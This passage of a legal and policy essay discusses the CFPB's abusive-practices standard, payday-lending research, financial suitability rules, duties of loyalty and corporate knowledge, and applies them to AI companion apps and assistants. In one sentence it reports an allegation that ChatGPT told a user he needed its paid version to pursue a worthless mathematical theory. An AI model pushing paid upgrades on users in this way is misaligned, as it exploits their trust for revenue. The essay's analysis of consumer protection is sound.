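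In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the statement along with 66 other guidance documents, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*. The withdrawal notice didn't dispute their content, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Act*. The ban is still in force because Congress wrote it into the statute. Courts can still read the statute the same way, but they no longer have the agency's backing.

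### The 2017 rule and its partial repeal

The CFPB's most ambitious use of the abusive standard was a 2017 rule on payday loans and similar products. According to the CFPB's *Payday, Vehicle Title, and Certain High-Cost Installment Loans*, the agency declared it unfair and abusive to make such a loan without reasonably determining that the borrower could repay it. The Center for Responsible Lending (2017), a group that campaigns against predatory lending, explains that lenders had to consider a customer's income, debts and basic living expenses, and whether the customer could repay without borrowing again. A woman who could repay $345 on payday, but would then need another loan for the rent, would fail this test.

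The CFPB focused on borrowers who renewed their loans many times. It found that many of them "did not expect that outcome", and that once they owed money they couldn't afford to repay, they generally had no reasonable way to avoid the harm. Lenders were therefore profiting from these borrowers' mistaken expectations.

The CFPB's forecasts show how much lenders relied on repeat borrowing. The agency assumed that a third of existing borrowers would pass the check for a first loan, about 11% for a second and 3.5% for a third, which would have cut lenders' payday revenue by more than 90%. But the rule let lenders skip the check for a loan of up to $500 if any follow-up loans got smaller. With this exemption, the CFPB expected revenue to fall by 71% to 76%, although only about 6% of existing borrowers would have been unable to start a new loan. It attributed 40% of the lost revenue to smaller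 loans and the rest to limits on further borrowing. On those figures, more than two-fifths of the industry's revenue depended on loans that the rule would have stopped.

The CFPB had measured how much lenders earned from repeat borrowing, but some repeat borrowers understood what they were taking on. The agency's legal case depended on how many had misjudged their future borrowing.

The CFPB reversed its position on this point in *Payday, Vehicle Title, and Certain High-Cost Installment Loans* (2020), which revoked the ability-to-repay requirement before lenders had to comply with it. The agency now held that borrowers did not need to predict their own borrowing accurately, as long as they understood the risk well enough to see that they should take steps to avoid it. It said they could take those steps before the first loan because other credit was available, and pointed to the millions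 of people who live in states that ban or severely restrict payday loans and still manage to borrow.

The CFPB also raised the standard of proof, requiring "robust and reliable" evidence for a rule that would eliminate most of a market. It decided that the evidence for the 2017 rule did not meet that standard, so it withdrew the finding that borrowers don't understand these loans. But it declined to find that borrowers do understand them, and it accepted that some people in long sequences of loans suffer financial harm.

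The change matters for any product on which some customers come to spend too much. Someone who signs up for a companion app may well have read that some users get carried away. That might count as understanding the risk on the 2020 view, but on the 2023 view, people can know that something bad might happen without understanding how likely it is to happen to them.

The 2017 rule's payment provisions survive. After two failed attempts in a row to withdraw money from a borrower's account, a lender must get new consent before trying again. A federal appeals court upheld these provisions, according to American Banker's *CFPB will not enforce payday lending rule*. Lenders had to comply from 30 March 2025, but two days earlier the CFPB announced that it would not prioritize enforcement. In July 2026 the agency confirmed that it would propose reconsidering these provisions too, according to the National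 Law Review's *CFPB’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda Tees Up Long-Awaited NPRM to Reconsider Payday Lending* (2026). It does not seem to have published that proposal by early December.

The agency has also eased its supervision by making it easier for lenders to get a passing grade from its examiners, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Adopts ‘Lighter Touch’ Bank Supervision Amid Funding Battle* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Rewrite CFPB Supervision and Enforcement Rules* (2026) describes a bill that House Republicans introduced in September, which would rewrite the agency's powers to make rules, supervise companies and bring cases.

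### Do borrowers misjudge their borrowing?

The best-known statistic on payday lending is the CFPB's finding that borrowers took out another loan within 30 days after more than 80% of payday loans in 2011 and 2012. The figure counts loans, not people, so it doesn't show that most borrowers get stuck. If one customer repays on the first payday and another renews eight times, they have taken out ten loans between them, and eight of those led to another loan. The rate is 80%, although half of the customers never renewed.

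Complaints are no better a guide. The CFPB received about 2,100 complaints about payday loans in 2019, when as many as 12 million people used them each year. The low number may mean that few borrowers felt misled, or that those who had misjudged their budgets blamed themselves.

Better evidence comes from checking borrowers' predictions against what they later do. *Assessing the Optimism of Payday Loan Borrowers* (Mann, 2013) surveyed borrowers as they took out loans and found that about 60% accurately predicted how long they would take to repay for good. Mann concluded that the data contradict the view that nearly all extended borrowing results from lenders' misrepresentation or borrowers' self-deception. Yet the CFPB relied on the same study in 2017, because many of the people who ended up in long sequences of loans had predicted wrongly. Both readings are fair, since most borrowers can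 be right while a mistaken minority provides a large part of the revenue.

Allcott and colleagues criticise Mann for not testing whether borrowers were too optimistic on average, and for surveying only people who hadn't borrowed in the previous 30 days. They ran a larger experiment in early 2019 with 1,205 customers at 41 stores of one lender in Indiana. Each customer estimated their chance of taking out another payday loan in the next eight weeks. The researchers compared these estimates with the lender's records and a state database that covers all payday lenders.

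On average, customers put the chance at 70%. The actual rate was 74% among those who were not offered a reward. People who had taken out three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated the chance by 20 percentage points, while more experienced borrowers were right on average.

Allcott and colleagues asked 103 specialists to predict the result. On average, the specialists expected borrowers to be wrong by 30 points, but the actual error was four. Anyone who relies on intuition to judge how well users understand AI companions could make a similar mistake.

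A smaller survey about car-title loans, which are secured by the borrower's vehicle, fits the same pattern. In Credit Slips' *The Behavioral Economics of Title Lending* (2013), 30% of the 50 first-time borrowers expected to pay off the loan within a month, compared with about 15% of the 84 people who had borrowed this way before. The samples are small, and the experienced group leaves out people who repaid quickly and never came back, so some of the apparent learning may just reflect who returned.

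If inexperienced borrowers lack information, a warning should change what they do. In 2011 Bertrand and Morse tested this by giving payday borrowers information about fees and the likelihood of repeat borrowing, and those who received it borrowed less. Later research found that similar disclosures also had a material effect when Texas introduced them statewide.

The experienced borrowers are harder to help because many of them predicted their behaviour correctly and disliked what they predicted. Allcott and colleagues offered participants a choice between a guaranteed sum of money and a $100 reward for staying out of payday debt for eight weeks. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 70% chance of borrowing without the reward and a 50% chance with it. If she cares only about the money, the reward is worth about $40 to her. If she would turn down a guaranteed $50 for it, she must also value the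 incentive to stop borrowing. On average, participants valued the reward about 30% more than the money alone would explain. More than half said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt.

Extra time doesn't seem to help borrowers repay either. Carter and colleagues' *Time to Repay or Time to Delay* studied a lender that charged 18% of the loan whatever its length. Similar customers might have seven days to repay or twenty, depending on the day they came in. Those with more time were no more likely to repay, which suggests that many borrowers put repayment off for as long as they can.

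The "lack of understanding" part of the abusive standard therefore fits new borrowers much better than experienced ones. Someone who knows she will renew her loan, and wishes she wouldn't, might have a claim based on her inability to protect her own interests. The CFPB read that phrase broadly in 2023, including customers who would find it difficult or expensive to leave a company. But its examples mostly concerned weak bargaining power, which is a different problem from a lack of self-control.

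### Price caps and access to credit

A price cap applies whether or not the borrower understood the loan. In 2006 Congress capped the cost of many loans to active-duty members of the military at 36% a year. At that rate, a lender could charge about $4 for a two-week loan of $300, instead of $45. The CFPB can't set a similar cap for everyone because the Dodd-Frank Act bars it from limiting interest rates. States can, and by 2020 eighteen of them and the District of Columbia had either banned payday loans or capped rates so low that most lenders left.

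Britain caps charges at a level that still allows short loans. Since January 2015, the FCA has limited interest and fees to 0.8% of the loan per day, default charges to £15, and total charges to the amount borrowed. A person who borrows £300 for two weeks pays at most £33.60. If she still hasn't repaid after 125 days, the charges reach £300 and must stop. Under the same cap, the woman with eight renewals would have paid at most $300 in fees instead of $405. The saving on a short loan is modest. The limit on total charges matters most for people who underestimated how long they would need the money, and it protects them without requiring the lender to identify them.

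Both kinds of cap can leave some people unable to borrow. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) presents this as the basic trade-off in limiting interest rates, which protects other people from unwise loans. The evidence on how many people lose access to loans is mixed. In one state where tighter rules closed many stores, CFPB researchers found that the median distance between payday stores outside metropolitan areas rose from 0.2 miles to 13.9. But after Colorado reformed its payday lending, the number of lenders fell sharply while the volume of lending stayed stable and loans became cheaper. The reform required loans to run for at least six months, so borrowers could repay in instalments. In 2018 Colorado voters added a 36% cap, and the CFPB now counts the state among those that prohibit short-term payday loans.

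Allcott and colleagues used their results to model how different rules would affect borrowers. In the model, banning payday loans made borrowers worse off, because most of them knew what they were getting into and had a use for the money. Limits on repeat borrowing made them better off in some versions, because they repaid sooner. The model assumes that the only problems are weak self-control and wrong predictions, and it covers only markets that already limit the size of loans. It therefore supports limiting repeat borrowing over a ban, but it can't show that regulators should remove existing limits.

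Another objection to ability-to-repay tests, made by Mann (2014) in *Do Defaults on Payday Loans Matter?*, is that they are inconsistent with the nature of the product. People often take out a payday loan because they don't have enough money for the next two weeks, so a test of whether they can repay in two weeks and still cover their expenses will exclude many of the people who want one.

### Measuring what a companion app earns from wrong predictions

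The payday research suggests how a regulator could test an AI companion. Suppose an app sells subscriptions and virtual gifts. The regulator could order the provider to ask 1,000 randomly chosen new users how much they expect to spend over the next six months. The regulator could then compare their answers with the billing records the provider already keeps.

| Number of users | Expected spending per user | Actual spending per user | Total revenue | Revenue beyond what users expected |
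|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | $40 | $40 | $24,000 | $0 |
| 300 | $40 | $120 | $36,000 | $24,000 |
| 100 | $60 | $400 | $40,000 | $34,000 |
| 1,000 in total | | | $100,000 | $58,000 |

Users who mispredicted their spending make up 40% of all users and bring in 76% of the revenue. Money that users didn't expect to spend makes up 58% of the revenue. Neither figure measures how much the provider gained because of the mistake, since some of these users may have found the companion better than they expected and been happy to pay more.

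To find out, the regulator needs a second random group of 1,000 users. At sign-up, the app tells them what similar users typically go on to spend. It then shows them a running total every month, similar to the disclosure Bertrand and Morse tested. If this group spends $85,000 over the same period, misprediction accounts for about $15,000, or 15% of the revenue. Of the three figures, this one is closest to the CFPB's question of whether the company would have gained as much if its customers had understood.

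If the informed group spends about $100,000, the provider could answer the charge that it profits from its users' lack of understanding. But those users might still resemble the experienced borrowers who wanted help to stop borrowing.

The experiment would be harder to run than it looks in the table. In this example 100 people provide 40% of the revenue, so a few very heavy spenders in either group could distort the comparison. A real test would therefore need far more than 1,000 users in each group. Asking people to predict their spending may also make them more careful, so the regulator should follow a third group that gets neither the question nor the warning. The Indiana researchers could see loans from every payday lender in the state, but a regulator studying one companion app would miss money that users spent on another. The researchers' agreement with the lender gave the lender no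 editorial control over the results, and a regulator would need the same independence from the provider.

The regulator should ask about use as well as spending, because a flat subscription reverses the payday lender's incentive. A provider that charges $20 a month profits from subscribers who expected to use the assistant every day and then forget to cancel, just as a gym can profit from members who stay at home. On a free tier with advertising, the regulator should compare the hours people expected to spend with the hours they spent, because the provider sells their attention to advertisers.

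Payday borrowers seem to learn from experience, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that high stakes and clear feedback help. A $20 charge on a card statement is easier to miss than a $345 bill on payday, so users of companion apps may learn more slowly, although researchers don't seem to have tested this.

Even a reliable figure of 15% wouldn't settle whether a practice was abusive, because Dodd-Frank sets no threshold. Under the CFPB's 2023 statement, a relatively small advantage could be unreasonable, and enforcers didn't need to quantify it. A court would probably also consider the provider's conduct. The 15% would look much worse if the provider had tested the running total, found that revenue fell and scrapped the total than if it had shown the total to everyone from the start.

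The test would miss the man in Case A, who correctly predicted that he would pay $20 a month but is mistaken about what he is paying for. The standard could still cover a mistake like his, because the CFPB read "conditions" to include any attribute of a product. An app's clear notice that the companion is an AI would defeat most deception claims, but it wouldn't automatically defeat a claim under this standard, since his misunderstanding need not be reasonable. The question of windfall would remain, because the provider gains nothing extra from his mistake if he would go on paying after learning the truth.

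### Why the standard stops at consumer finance

None of this applies to an AI companion today, because the CFPB may declare a practice abusive only "in connection with the provision of a consumer financial product or service", according to the statutory text on FindLaw. A chatbot subscription is not a financial product, and paying for it with a credit card doesn't make it one. The FTC can act against companies outside finance, but only over unfair or deceptive practices.

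The borrower in Case B is the exception because she is taking out a loan, so the abusive standard covers the lender. It less clearly covers the assistant's provider, because Dodd-Frank exempts companies that only sell advertising space. But an assistant that chose a loan for her after she described her money problems arguably did more than advertise. If it had presented itself as being on her side, she could also argue that she reasonably relied on it. Whether it should have checked that the loan suited her is a separate question.

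Congress could extend the standard by removing its references to financial products. The CFPB's objection to companies that gain when their customers are harmed would apply equally to other industries. But harm in finance is usually a sum of money that a regulator can find in account records, whereas people disagree about whether spending evenings with an AI companion for a year harms a user at all. Gyms, streaming services and many software companies also earn money from customers who misjudged how much they would use the product, and a general ban would leave these companies unsure how much of this revenue was too much. The payday-lending record is also a reason for caution, since the CFPB took opposite views of the same borrowers within three years.

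States can pass broader laws. In 2025, New York's legislature voted to add unfair and abusive practices to the state's general consumer law, which is not limited to finance. If the attorney general used that law against a companion app, the first thing to request would be the provider's billing records.

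## Should an AI assistant have to check that its suggestions suit the user?

If the borrower in Case B had told a stockbroker instead of an AI assistant that she couldn't pay her rent, he would not have been allowed to recommend a risky share to her, even if he described it honestly and she fully understood it. Financial regulators call this duty suitability. It protects sceptical and trusting customers alike, so nobody has to identify a vulnerable group or decide how careful an average consumer would have been.

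### What a broker has to check

The duty starts when a broker makes a recommendation. A broker who only carries out a customer's own order doesn't have to check whether it suits the customer.

Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, a broker who recommends an investment must first make a reasonable effort to learn the customer's age, finances, tax status, other investments, experience and goals, as well as how soon she will need the money and how much risk she can tolerate. Asking her is usually enough, according to FINRA's guidance on the rule. If she won't answer, the broker can't make assumptions instead, and he can make the recommendation only if he knows enough without the answer. He also can't rely on her answers alone if she shows clear signs of diminished capacity.

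The rule then imposes three obligations:

- **Reasonable basis.** The broker must understand the product well enough to believe that it suits at least some investors.
- **Customer-specific suitability.** He must have good reason to think that it suits this customer.
- **Quantitative suitability.** A series of recommendations must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one looks fine alone.

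Suppose a woman of 68 has $50,000 and needs most of it for a new roof next year. A speculative biotech share may suit some investors, but it doesn't suit her, because she can't wait for the price to recover if it falls. If the broker instead recommends only solid companies but persuades her to swap one for another every few weeks, at a cost of $10,000 a year, her account has to grow by 20% a year before she gains anything. Together, the trades could break the rule even though no single trade would.

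Quantitative suitability would be useful against companion apps because consumer law mostly treats each purchase separately. A single $10 virtual gift does little harm, but a companion that prompts a pensioner to buy 60 a month costs him $600.

Brokers can't disclaim any of these responsibilities. They also can't recommend a continuing purchase unless they have reason to believe the customer can afford to keep it up.

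Since 2020, brokers advising people about their personal investments have had to follow a stricter SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest. Rule 2111 no longer applies to that advice and now mostly protects other customers, such as companies. The SEC's rule includes obligations on disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance, and a broker must not put his own interests ahead of the customer's. If three funds would all suit her, he can't choose among them based on which pays him the highest commission. Sidley's *SEC publishes additional interpretive guidance on Reg BI* explains that a firm selling only a limited menu of products may have to recommend nothing if none of them is right for her. An assistant that suggests only its sponsors' products also has a limited menu, but it isn't required to recommend nothing when none of them suits the user.

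Even this rule applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first throughout the relationship, as SEC staff point out in *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care 2*.

### Three levels of checking in the EU

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, adjusts the check to the way the customer buys.

| How the customer buys | What the firm must find out | What happens if the product doesn't fit |
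|---|---|---|
| On the firm's advice ("suitability") | Knowledge, experience, finances, capacity for loss, goals and tolerance for risk | The firm must not recommend it |
| A complex product, without advice ("appropriateness") | Knowledge and experience | The firm must warn the customer but may still sell it |
| A simple product, on the customer's own initiative ("execution only") | Nothing | The firm must have told the customer that it makes no check |

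The appropriateness test comes closest to a rule for users with little understanding, because it tests what buyers know, not what they can afford. An AI companion app could ask new subscribers who writes the companion's messages. The man in Case A would answer that a woman does, and the app would have to tell him that he was wrong. A warning that corrects a mistake he has just made might work better than a banner he has scrolled past for a year. But under the MiFID II model the app could still accept his subscription, and he might dismiss the warning as a formality.

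A dishonest provider could also write questions that nobody fails.

### Who is the product for?

Suitability rules apply to individual sales, while EU and UK target-market rules apply earlier, when a firm designs an investment. The firm has to decide what kind of customer the product is for, identify groups whose needs it doesn't meet, and plan its sales accordingly. A company that did this for an AI companion would have to write down whether the product is for people with dementia or delusions, and consider what to do if such people subscribe. Williams and colleagues' simulation is a good reason to want such a document, because the chatbot harmed 2% of users and an average across all users would have hidden the harm.

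The UK's Consumer Duty goes further, requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Since July 2023, it has applied to financial products on sale. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, explains that products must meet customers' needs and offer fair value, and that firms must communicate in a way that lets people make properly informed decisions. Where appropriate, firms must also test their messages on customers before using them and monitor how different groups fare afterwards.

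Most of the consumer law that now applies to AI assistants doesn't require this testing. The Italian competition authority accepted DeepSeek's new warnings about hallucinations without any evidence that users would notice them. Under something like the Consumer Duty, DeepSeek would have had to show the banner to a sample of users and ask them what it meant. If a third of them still thought the answers were always right, the company would have had to try something else.

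The Consumer Duty has its own weaknesses as a model. Customers can't sue a firm for breaching it, so enforcement depends on the FCA. Mills also expects firms to find it harder to show that customers understand a service when each of them sees something different, or when an AI system makes thousands of small decisions for them. A bank can test one leaflet on 200 people, but a chatbot writes a new reply for every user, so its provider could test only samples.

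### Suggestions for groups of similar people

Full financial advice is expensive, partly because the adviser must learn a lot about each client. Only about 9% of UK consumers get it. In April 2026 Britain introduced a cheaper alternative called targeted support, which lets authorised firms make suggestions about pensions and investments to groups of people who share characteristics. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) estimates that the existing markets for advice and guidance underserve about 23 million people.

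A firm picks a situation in which customers need help, then defines a group and prepares one suggestion for everyone in it. For example, it might suggest a diversified fund to people in their forties who have no debts, plenty of cash and no investments. Before making the suggestion to someone, it checks that she belongs to the group. The suggestion has to suit the group as a whole, and the firm doesn't need to assess whether it suits each individual, according to Linklaters' *Target support is coming*. The firm also doesn't have to collect more information than the service needs, according to TLT's *FCA's guidance on targeted support in consumer segment design*.

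The firm must still withhold the suggestion if it knows, or ought reasonably to know, of anything indicating that it may be unsuitable. That includes information the customer volunteers, according to CMS's *Targeted support*. If the woman in her forties mentions that she is buying a house in the spring, the firm can't then suggest the fund. The firm must also label the service as targeted support and tell her if it suggests only its own products.

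This rule would be easier to apply to AI assistants than a broker's full check would be. People tell a chatbot far more than they tell a pension website, so a provider would only have to stop its system from making paid suggestions that conflict with what the user has already said, and wouldn't have to question anyone. The borrower in Case B has said that she can't pay her rent, so the provider would have to remove the loan offer from her chat.

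### When does software make a recommendation?

American regulators faced a version of this problem when brokers moved online. *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), from NASD Regulation, a predecessor of FINRA, sets an objective test. A message is probably a recommendation if the customer would reasonably take it as a "call to action", and the more closely a firm tailors it to one customer, the more likely it is to count as one. The test is the same whether an employee or a computer program initiated the message.

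In the notice's examples, a search tool that lets customers sort the whole market by criteria they choose does not make a recommendation, provided the firm hasn't built it to favour certain securities. A tool makes a recommendation if it takes a customer's age, finances and tolerance for risk and then lists particular securities. A firm also makes one if it analyses a customer's online activity, with or without her knowledge, and sends her an investment suggestion based on it.

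An assistant that is told about a user's money troubles and then names a lender looks much like the tool that lists securities. A sponsored offer that the system picked because of the user's conversation looks like the pushed suggestion. Only an advertisement shown to every user, regardless of what they discuss, would clearly fall outside the test. On ordinary principles, therefore, the assistant in Case B makes a recommendation.

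The conclusion has no legal effect for her, because Rule 2111 applies to FINRA's member firms when they recommend securities. A personal loan is not a security, and a chatbot's provider is not normally a broker. Regulation Best Interest has the same limit. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* explains that the regulation defines a retail customer as someone who receives a recommendation from a broker-dealer. She might be better protected in Britain, where introducing borrowers to lenders as a business is a regulated activity called credit broking. An assistant that earned a fee for each introduction might need the FCA's permission.

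In July 2023 the SEC proposed rules for software that steers investors. They covered brokers and advisers who use predictive technology, such as an app that learns which prompts make a customer trade more. A firm would have had to check whether the technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors' and, if it did, eliminate or neutralise the effect rather than just tell customers about the conflict.

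That would have been a big improvement for credulous people, who gain the least from disclosure. But the SEC defined the technology so broadly that critics thought the rule could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. They also objected to departing from the usual system, in which firms disclose conflicts and customers consent to them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 and hasn't adopted anything like it. In any case, the rule would have applied only to firms the SEC already regulates.

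### Adviser or publisher?

A provider whose assistant discusses shares faces a different statute, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Under the Act, anyone in the business of giving advice about securities for pay may be an investment adviser, with a fiduciary duty to clients. The Act excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation", and a provider would probably claim that exclusion.

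The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he committed several crimes, including taking a client's money, but he went on selling investment newsletters. The Supreme Court let him continue because every subscriber got the same newsletter, which he did not tailor to anyone's portfolio or needs. He therefore counted as a publisher under the Investment Advisers Act, as long as his dealings with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal". The Court also said that a genuine publication contains disinterested commentary rather than promotional material.

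An assistant's explanation of what an index fund is would easily pass this test. An answer to "I'm 68, I have $50,000 and my roof leaks, what should I buy?" would not, because it is given to one user and based on that user's circumstances. Paid placement weakens the provider's claim further, since a sponsored suggestion isn't disinterested. The provider would have a better defence in arguing that it isn't in the business of securities advice and runs a general service that answers questions on many subjects, including shares.

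Justice White, who agreed with the result in *Lowe*, argued that someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" is practising a profession, which the state can regulate more freely than it can regulate publishing. The Supreme Court has since grown more sceptical of special rules for professionals' speech, notably in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). A law that imposed suitability on AI assistants would therefore be safest from a free-speech challenge if it covered paid recommendations but not ordinary conversation.

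### What regulators have said about chatbots

Britain's FCA has dealt with the question most directly. In *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, it says that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, but that a tool a company sets up specifically to give financial advice probably would be. A lot therefore depends on what the provider built the tool to do. Under the American notice of 2001, the test is based on the message the customer received. This test is better for credulous users because they see only the message.

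In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026), a solicitor who specialises in financial services, accepts that there are legal complications but thinks the FCA's claim that chatbot users receive no regulated advice "deserves serious scrutiny". Mills gives reasons to share his doubt. In Britain, regulated advice means a personal recommendation based on someone's circumstances, and chatbots can now produce recommendations more personal than anything targeted support allows. Regulated firms complain that they can't offer the same help without taking on obligations that their unregulated rivals avoid. Mills also expects the regulatory boundary to blur further as providers adopt referral fees and paid placement.

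In July 2026 Mills recommended that the FCA review the use of general-purpose AI tools in personal finance within three to six months, then decide whether to change its guidance or ask the government for new rules. By October the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). Grice's *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, called on providers to explain the limits of their models' financial advice through clear and consistent disclaimers. Three days later another FCA official, Sara Woodroffe, said the regulator would not press for legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

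The FCA forbids financial firms to rely on untested warnings, but for now it is asking AI providers for warnings. Its own survey suggests that the usual warning, that AI can make mistakes, won't do much. In July 2026 it questioned 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were thinking of buying some. Almost three-quarters already knew that AI can give inaccurate information. Yet 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% wrongly thought that they could get compensation if the advice went wrong. A useful warning would tell users that they won't be compensated.

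These users assume that a service that talks like an adviser has an adviser's legal obligations, which is reasonable for someone who doesn't know the law. They are not credulous in the ordinary sense, and many would pass a test of alertness.

According to Mills, however, about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice, nearly three times the share who use a regulated adviser. If the full duty extended to chatbots and made their providers as liable as brokers for every answer about money, some providers would block the subject, and people who can't afford an adviser would lose the only personal help they have. That loss is easier to justify if the duty applies only where somebody pays the provider for the suggestion.

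### A duty of loyalty

Some lawyers would start from the relationship between the user and the company rather than from the product. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed that the law should treat some online companies a little like doctors and lawyers, because users have to give them sensitive information, depend on them and can't see what they do with what they learn. These companies would owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though lighter ones than a doctor's. A company could still sell advertising, but it couldn't win people's trust and then use their information against them.

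Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the company makes money by keeping people online and selling their attention, its interests conflict with its users' every day, and it can hardly be their fiduciary. They also feared that the proposal would leave that business model in place, make it look respectable and distract legislators from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies or restricting how they earn money.

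Balkin replied in 2020 that a duty to users would be a law like any other. Directors have to make a company obey environmental law even when polluting would be more profitable, and shareholders can't complain about it. Another law professor, Andrew Tuch, defended the proposal on similar grounds. This refutes the claim that directors couldn't legally serve both users and shareholders. The practical objection remains, because a company that loses money by being loyal will look for the cheapest behaviour that a court might accept as loyal.

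All of them were writing mainly about companies like Facebook, but the analogy with a doctor fits AI assistants better. People privately ask an assistant what to do about a lump or a debt and get an individual answer, and they rarely use a news feed that way. An assistant funded by subscriptions could also be fairly loyal to its users without giving up its business. Khan and Pozen's objection applies fully to a free assistant that sells advertising, and to an AI companion whose revenue depends on users' attachment.

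US legislators have tried to write the idea into law, but Congress has not passed the Data Care Act, which Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018. The bill would stop online services from using identifying data to benefit themselves to a user's detriment if the result would be foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or would be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. A provider that used a woman's remarks about her rent to sell her a ruinous loan might well break such a rule. The rule might not cover a provider that used a man's loneliness to keep him subscribed at $20 a month, since his financial loss is small.

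North Carolina's Senate Bill 624, introduced in 2025, goes much further in regulating chatbots. It would bar providers from designing them in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests. Providers would have to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and put users' psychological wellbeing ahead of keeping them engaged. Chatbots that deal substantially with health information would need a licence. The rule on dependence covers adults too, so it would apply to the man in Case A, whom the EU's proposed KIDS Act leaves out. The bill would also leave a judge to decide what his best interests are.

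### Suitable for what?

Suitability is easier to check in finance than for a general assistant, and the most basic reason is that financial products are defined. A broker can compare a fund's fees and risks with a customer's goals. An assistant produces millions of answers, and no one could say in advance what kind of person each one suits.

That problem mostly disappears if the duty covers only products that the provider sells or takes money to suggest. Like a loan, the premium tier in Case C has a price and a seller. If the assistant recommended the upgrade, a suitability rule would require it to know why the user wanted the premium tier. He would say that he wanted answers with the medical facts checked. The premium tier doesn't check them, so the recommendation would be unsuitable whatever the sales page promised. He wouldn't have to prove that anyone had misled him or that other customers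 read the page as he did. If Florida's account is right, the same rule would have prohibited ChatGPT's advice to Allan Brooks that he needed the paid version to work out a mathematical theory, which was worthless.

But someone would have to enforce the duty. Brokers have to register, keep records and submit to inspections, and they can lose the right to work. AI providers have no such licence, so a suitability rule would depend on lawsuits by people who often don't know that anything has gone wrong.

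Case A is harder because the man found the companion and subscribed without any recommendation, which is close to what MiFID II calls execution only. A duty to check would begin when the companion suggested a gift or a more expensive plan. Somebody would then have to decide whether more companionship suits him, and there is no agreed way to weigh his pleasure in it against a false belief. A strict regulator might decide that the product suits only people who already have plenty of friends, which would exclude nearly everyone who wants it.

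Beliefs raise the same difficulty. An adviser can ask a client how much money he could bear to lose, but no similar question would show how much flattery a person can hear before it damages his judgment.

The remaining problem is the questions a check would require. A proper check on a companion subscription would have to cover the user's mental health, isolation and income, and many people would resent a chatbot that asked, or lie to it. A rule modelled on targeted support would avoid these questions, but it would give little protection to the man in Case A, who takes it for granted that his companion is a woman and so has never mentioned it.

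## Can a provider be expected to know which users are credulous?

The man in Case A has never typed that his companion is a woman, but after a year his chats probably contain plenty of hints that he believes it. He may have asked when she can visit, or offered to pay her train fare. The app's provider stores every word, but perhaps none of its employees has read any of it. Most of the rules that might help him apply only if the provider knew or could have foreseen certain things, and they differ on what those things are.

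### Knowing about a person and knowing about a group

Suppose a companion app has a million users. Its research team runs an anonymous survey and estimates that 2% of users believe a human writes the messages. The company knows it has about 20,000 such users, but it can't tell which users they are.

| What the company must know or foresee | Where the standard appears | Is the survey enough? |
|---|---|---|
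| Actual knowledge of one person's misfortune | The UCPD's rules on aggressive practices | No |
| What it knew or should have known | California's rules on elder abuse and trebled penalties | Perhaps, if a reasonable company would have looked further |
| A foreseeable effect on a group | The vulnerable-group test, in the EU and Britain | Yes |
| "Reasonable certainty" that one person is vulnerable | The proposed DFA's rule on personalised prices | No |

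The group standard is easy for a claimant to meet. The man in Case A would still lose under the UCPD, whatever the provider foresaw, because he is more credulous than the average older person.

The DFA's phrase "reasonable certainty" appeared earlier in the Digital Services Act, which, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, bans platforms from showing profiling-based advertisements when they are aware with reasonable certainty that a user is a minor. The standard makes sense for age, because users have a date of birth and may have entered it in a form, but there is no equivalent record for credulity. The DFA also would not require traders to process extra personal data to find out who is vulnerable, so a provider that never checked would rarely be reasonably certain that a user was credulous.

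Courts have a partial answer to companies that choose not to find out. In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia repeated an older rule that, for people accused of helping to commit an offence, wilful blindness counts as knowledge but negligence and recklessness do not. On that approach, an executive who cancelled the survey because he feared the result would be treated as knowing it, while one who never thought of running it would not.

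"Should have known" is a more demanding standard, and AI may make it more demanding still. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on corporate knowledge, argues that the legal standard must change when a search that once took a month takes milliseconds. A companion provider could have a model read every conversation overnight and list the users who seem to think they are talking to a human. The provider would struggle to argue that this search was too expensive, but would have a better defence in arguing that the list would contain many mistakes.

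### A guarantee, a casino and a general store

Australian judges have argued for longer than most about knowledge of another party's weakness, through the doctrine of unconscionable conduct. The older version of the doctrine comes from equity, the body of judge-made rules that lets a court undo an unfair bargain. In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an elderly Italian couple with limited English guaranteed the debts of their son's building company. They thought their liability was capped at $50,000, but it was unlimited. The bank's manager knew that the company was in serious trouble, and the couple had no independent advice.

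The High Court set the guarantee aside because the couple were at a "special disadvantage" and the bank had taken unfair advantage of it. Justice Mason held that the bank didn't need actual knowledge of the disadvantage. It was enough if the bank was aware of facts that would raise the possibility in any reasonable person's mind.

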